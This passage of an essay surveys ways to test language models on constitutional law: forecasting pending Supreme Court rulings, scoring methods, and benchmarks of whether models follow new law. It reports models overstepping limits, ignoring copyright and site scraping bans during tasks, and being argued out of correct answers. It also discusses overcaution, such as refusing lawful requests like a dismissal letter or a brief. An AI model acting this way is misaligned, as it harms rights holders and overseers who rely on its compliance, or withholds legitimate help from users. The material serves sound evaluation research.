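A tester who does not want to reveal the predictions yet can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that contains them. Any change to the file changes the code, so after the ruling anyone can check that the tester did not edit the predictions. The tester still has to announce in advance how many files there are, because someone could prepare several and reveal only the successful one.

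The main drawback is delay, since a case argued in October may stay undecided until June, and the model may have a successor by then. After the ruling, the tester cannot add newer models or fix a badly worded prompt. Ma and colleagues object that this wastes the work of writing and reviewing questions, because each can be used only once.

### Tests that renew their questions

Some forecasting benchmarks handle expiry by replacing their questions. ForecastBench issues 1,000 questions every two weeks, drawn from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public datasets. Karger and colleagues include only questions with no known answer yet, because fixed question sets become obsolete as cutoffs advance, stated cutoffs may be wrong, and developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their scores.

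The Supreme Court cannot supply questions at that rate, and ForecastBench's methods of stretching its supply would not work well for court cases. Half of the questions in each set are paired, asking for the probability of every combination of two outcomes. Pairing pending cases could show whether a model expects them to come out the same way, but it would not add a new dispute. ForecastBench also gives unresolved market questions a provisional score based on the crowd's forecast from the previous day. For a pending constitutional case, that would reward a model for copying the betting odds.

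AntiLeakBench, by Wu and colleagues, generates new test questions without human labor. Its software searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for entries that changed after a model's cutoff. It then finds a Wikipedia article revised since the cutoff that supports the new fact, and fills in a question template. Human reviewers found about 97% of the answers correct. Wu and colleagues argue that benchmarks maintained by hand tend to go out of date, and cite RealTimeQA and KoLA, which had barely been updated.

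The automation works because each Wikidata fact has a simple form (a player, a relation, a team) with a start date and often an end date. Software could process a ruling's date, disposition and votes the same way, but someone with legal training would still have to write down the holding. That work is manageable at about 17 constitutional rulings a year, so automation would help a court test less than a test built from thousands of sports and business facts.

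Pastcasting keeps old questions in use by having a model forecast a past event from material published before it. Bench to the Future, which Ma and colleagues compare with their own framework, saves web pages in advance and updates the list of eligible questions as cutoffs advance. These tests are repeatable and give immediate results, but someone has to build the archive before the ruling, and models with later cutoffs can use less of it. Under Ma and colleagues' rule, a model with training data up to August 2026 cannot be tested on any item from OT2025.

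### Using expired rulings to check recall

Once the newest models have trained on a ruling, a tester can still use it to check what they remember, and so whether their knowledge of the law is current. This matters to anyone who relies on them for legal advice.

Testing a model on rulings it has probably seen takes little extra work, because the tester already has the answer key, but the results have to stay separate from those on unseen rulings. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time on cases they had probably seen. If a model scores 91% on 50 such rulings and 75% on 50 unseen ones, its combined score is 83%. Newer models that had seen more of the rulings would score higher even if their reasoning were no better. To keep the two groups separate, the tester can store each ruling's date with its test item and sort the items again for each new model.

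## What a correct answer says about obeying a constitution

A model that correctly predicts the winner of a constitutional case may have forecast how nine particular Justices would vote, or it may have worked out what the Constitution requires. Neither ability guarantees that the model will obey the Constitution when a user asks for something the Constitution forbids.

The US Constitution mostly limits governments. A blogger who deletes a critic's comments does not violate the First Amendment, but a city that does so on its official page may. Constitutional limits therefore affect a model's work mainly when it is helping officials, for example by drafting an ordinance, a warrant application or a dismissal letter.

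### Four questions about one firing

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences. Federal law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for cause, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). A federal judge sided with Slaughter that July, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. In September the Court let Trump remove her while the case continued. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that the law and *Humphrey's Executor* forbade the firing, as Good Morning America reported. On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3 and held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

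A tester could have asked about this dispute in May 2026 in at least four ways:

| Question | What it tests | Good answer in May | Answer after June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Court rule for Trump? | Forecasting | Probably | Yes |
| Under existing precedent, may a president fire an FTC commissioner over policy? | Applying settled law | No | Yes |
| Does the Constitution let Congress protect commissioners from removal? | Working out what the Constitution requires | Open to argument | No |
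| "Write the dismissal letter and ignore the legal problems." | Acting within the law | Point out that the law and precedent forbid the firing | Write the letter |

The ruling was fairly easy to predict. Legal experts had long expected the Court to rule this way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Chief Justice Roberts had called the precedent a "dried husk" at oral argument. Predictions based only on the Justices' usual ideological alignment would have been right for all nine votes.

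A model that carefully applied *Humphrey's Executor* would have given the opposite answer. If the tester had asked only "Can the president fire an FTC commissioner?" and graded answers against the June ruling, they would have marked a correct statement of the law in May as wrong. Adding "Decide as the Supreme Court would" favors a model that can predict the Court's rulings, while "Apply existing precedent" favors one that knows the law.

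### Final but not infallible

The argument for using the Court's ruling as the answer key is that someone has to make the final decision about what the Constitution means. Police departments, city councils and lower courts must follow the Court's reading whether or not they agree with it.

The reply is that having the last word does not make the Court right. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Justices are "infallible only because we are final." H. L. A. Hart, who had objected to treating law as a prediction of what courts will do, compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can apply it badly. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, it would be a different game.

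The Court sometimes decides that an earlier ruling was wrong. *Humphrey's Executor* provided the official answer on FTC commissioners for about 90 years, and that answer has now been reversed. A model that argued against the precedent in 2020 would have failed the test then, but would pass now with the same reasoning.

Suppose the Court splits 5–4 and a model has given the dissenters' answer for the dissenters' reasons. Under the answer key, the model is wrong, although the question was open until the ruling and one changed vote would have made the model right. That mark is fair if the test is about what an official must do after the ruling, because a dissent isn't binding. But it doesn't show how well the model reasons about an open question, only that the model disagreed with five Justices.

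### Credit for the losing side

One remedy is to give each answer credit equal to the share of the Justices who agreed with it:

| Vote | Credit for the majority's answer | Credit for the dissenters' answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 7–2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 6–3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5–4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Another remedy is to give no credit for the dissenters' answer but to count divided cases for less. If s is the majority's share of the votes, a natural weight is

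w = 2s − 1

which is 1 for a unanimous ruling and 0.11 for a 5–4 ruling. The two remedies rank models identically. For any one case, the credit under the first is always 1 − s higher than under the second, whichever answer the model gave.

Either remedy makes a small sample smaller. Suppose that a term's 17 constitutional rulings include six unanimous ones, three decided 7–2, six decided 6–3 and two decided 5–4. The usual formula for the effective number of cases is

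(Σw)² / Σw²

which here gives about 13.

The vote is also a rough measure of how open a question was. A 6–3 split may reflect the Justices' general philosophies more than the difficulty of the case, and a Court with different members might have split differently or not at all. Nine Justices may agree only because they found a narrow ground that avoids the hard question. Weighting cases by vote also gives the least influence to the disputes that divide the Court most, which are often the ones people care about.

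Reporting the ordinary score separately for unanimous and divided rulings is simpler. A wrong answer on a unanimous ruling is stronger evidence of a legal mistake than one on a divided ruling, because Justices who often disagree all rejected the model's answer.

### How models decide when they play the judge

Experiments with invented or altered cases can show what influences a model's decision, which a score on real rulings cannot. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The legal question was whether someone who aids an army must have "specifically directed" the help toward its crimes. Half the judges received a precedent supporting the conviction, and half received one supporting reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who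 mocked the tribunal.

Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. When the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time and the unsympathetic defendant's in 24 of 25 runs. The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction about 40% of the time and the unsympathetic defendant's every time. GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of 91 law students in an earlier version of the experiment.

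However, GPT-4o did not follow precedent very strictly. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and about 76% (calculated from the published regression) when the precedent supported reversal. It read summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because of its length limit. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who departed from one did not necessarily break the law.

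The same study shows how much a model's answers can depend on the wording of the question. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. The precedent had affected its own decisions but made almost no difference to its forecasts. Those forecasts were slightly further from the real judges' decisions than GPT-4o's own decisions had been.

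Telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account removed the effect of precedent on its decisions, though it did not make the model more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant. An instruction to consider a legally irrelevant factor can therefore weaken a model's use of the law even if the factor itself has no visible effect.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a second replication, which used a more ordinary dispute. A court had assessed a crash victim's pain and suffering at $750,000, and the judge had to choose between Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so only 52% of the time. All 200 runs used versions of this one dispute, so they show that GPT-5 is consistent more than that it can handle a wide range of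 disputes.

Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have departed from the designers' answer because they wanted the victim to receive full compensation. The judges departed from that answer more often under South Dakota's flexible standard (the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case) than under Wyoming's fixed rule (the state where the crash happened), though the difference was not statistically significant. Posner and Saran point out that a flexible standard may permit the judges' choice, so it is not necessarily an error.

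Much of constitutional law consists of flexible standards, such as the ban on "unreasonable" searches. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore better evidence that it can apply a clear rule than that it can judge what is reasonable. Posner and Saran doubt that anyone can say objectively whether the models or the judges decided better. Still, an assistant that drafts documents for a city is usually safer following precedent. On a test based on post-cutoff rulings, it can lose points for doing so whenever the Court overrules a precedent, as it did in *Slaughter*.

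### How far arguments sway a model

A model's answer to a constitutional question can also depend on which side argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each appeal had at least one dissenting judge, which they treated as a sign that the question had no clear right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Some of these set-ups were the same model with different reasoning settings, and two had also written arguments.

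The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so if their skill made no difference, each should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that for a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. An advocate who wins 75% of the time gives a p of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, p ranged from 0.08 to about 0.2, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. Between the strongest and weakest advocates, the stronger one won from 63% to more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

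A low p does not necessarily indicate independent judgment, because models that seemed hard to persuade were sometimes just poor at telling the arguments apart. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest values, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. Across all the judges, this rate ranged from 11% to 58%.

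A good judge should respond to better arguments, so a p of zero is not the goal. But law graduates who compared the arguments disagreed with the models about which advocate was weakest, and agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. The models were evidently responding to more than legal merit as these readers saw it.

If a test on a pending case includes both sides' briefs, the score depends partly on which side hired the better lawyers. The tester can at least run each case twice, once with the briefs in each order, and count an answer as stable only if it stays the same.

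One-sided pressure is closer to what a user might apply. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the argument against its earlier decision, it changed its answer in 11% of trials. This rose to 55% when they also showed it that earlier decision, as in an ongoing conversation. An official who keeps arguing that the Constitution does not apply might therefore persuade a model that first answered correctly.

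### Giving the model the new ruling

A post-cutoff ruling can also test whether a model follows new law. The tester puts the opinion in the prompt and asks a question whose answer the ruling changed. The model no longer has to guess what the Court will do, so the objection about finality no longer applies. The model is right to follow the majority even if it finds the dissent more convincing.

The model first has to identify what has changed. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley tested this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), using 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of each overruling decision, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and asked which cases the decision had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named them all correctly 73% of the time, and GPT-5 71%.

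When the question named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 answered correctly 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 42%, mostly because Gemini answered "unknown" in 131 cases. The right answer was always yes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82% of decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those from before 1882. These 2025 models may have been trained on many of these cases, so the scores do not show how well they would handle an unfamiliar ruling.

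A model that recognizes an overruling still has to apply the new rule to someone's problem. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested this second step in *Asking For An Old Friend*, using 115 questions about German statutory provisions that had changed after the models' cutoff. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction. Until the end of 2024 the law required a signed document, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

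| Share of outcomes fully correct | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 40% | 24% |
| With web search | 47% | 63% |
| With the statute as it stood on the relevant date | 83% | 83–87% |

Supplying the right text therefore solved most of the problem. But even when the models had the right statute, graders rated their reasoning fully correct in only about half the answers. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer from memory, so it often applied the old law with confidence. Prior and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to legal systems built on precedent, where a new rule may be spread across a long opinion instead of stated in a short provision.

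Other tests also use changes in legislation. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 types of statutory change, and *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of Korean law, cites it as evidence that models often fail to adjust their judgments after a revision. However, the right law is sometimes an older version. *NitiBench+* (2026) grades answers about Thai court decisions against the law in force on the day of each decision, and supplying the current text of an amended law lowered scores by 0.25.

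For a constitutional version, the tester could give the *Slaughter* opinion to a model with a January 2026 cutoff and ask whether the president may fire an FTC commissioner over policy. If the model said no, it would still be following *Humphrey's Executor*. The tester should also ask about a firing that the ruling did not permit. On the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). If the model had both opinions in its prompt and approved her firing too, it would be applying the new rule too broadly.

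A model should not believe every document that looks like a ruling, because a user could paste in a fake one. A tester could include an invented opinion and see whether the model suggests checking it before an official relies on it.

### Acting within the law

A model can state the law correctly and then ignore it while carrying out a task. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked 11 models to choose images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 images were under copyright and the rest were in the public domain. The models could check which were which by opening a file of information about each image.

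With neutral instructions, the models chose a copyrighted image in 38–50% of runs, not much better than choosing at random. Instructing them to respect copyright cut that to 10–25%, so they were able to check but often didn't unless told to. People without legal training chose a copyrighted image 36% of the time with neutral instructions, about as often as the better models, but almost never did after the reminder.

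When the user said not to worry about licenses, the violation rate rose to 52–67% in the four open-weights models. It fell below the neutral rate in all seven proprietary models, perhaps because even a dismissive mention of licenses prompted them to check. In a sample of 100 violations, the most common failure was never opening the file with the copyright information, which accounted for about 45%. The model recognized the risk and put the user's instruction first in only about 10%. Test questions that point out a constitutional issue can miss the more common failure, because the model doesn't have to find the issue itself.

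Other studies found similar problems. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), AI agents that collected website data under neutral instructions complied with the sites' bans on automated collection less than 5% of the time. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law in response to harmless-looking requests. These studies are part of legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. None of these tests measures constitutional compliance, but a tester could adapt their approach by giving a model a city clerk's job and hiding the constitutional problem in an ordinary task.

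A test of whether a model obeys a constitution would need lawful requests as well as unlawful ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A new ruling can supply both by making a previously unlawful request lawful. Before June 29, 2026, a model asked to write a letter firing an FTC commissioner over policy should have warned that the firing was illegal under *Humphrey's Executor*. Since the ruling that day, refusing to write the letter for that reason has been a mistake.

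The tester also has to allow for lawful challenges to precedent. Trump's lawyers asked the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and won. A model would have been too cautious if it had refused to help write their brief, but it would have been wrong to tell them that the precedent was not an obstacle.
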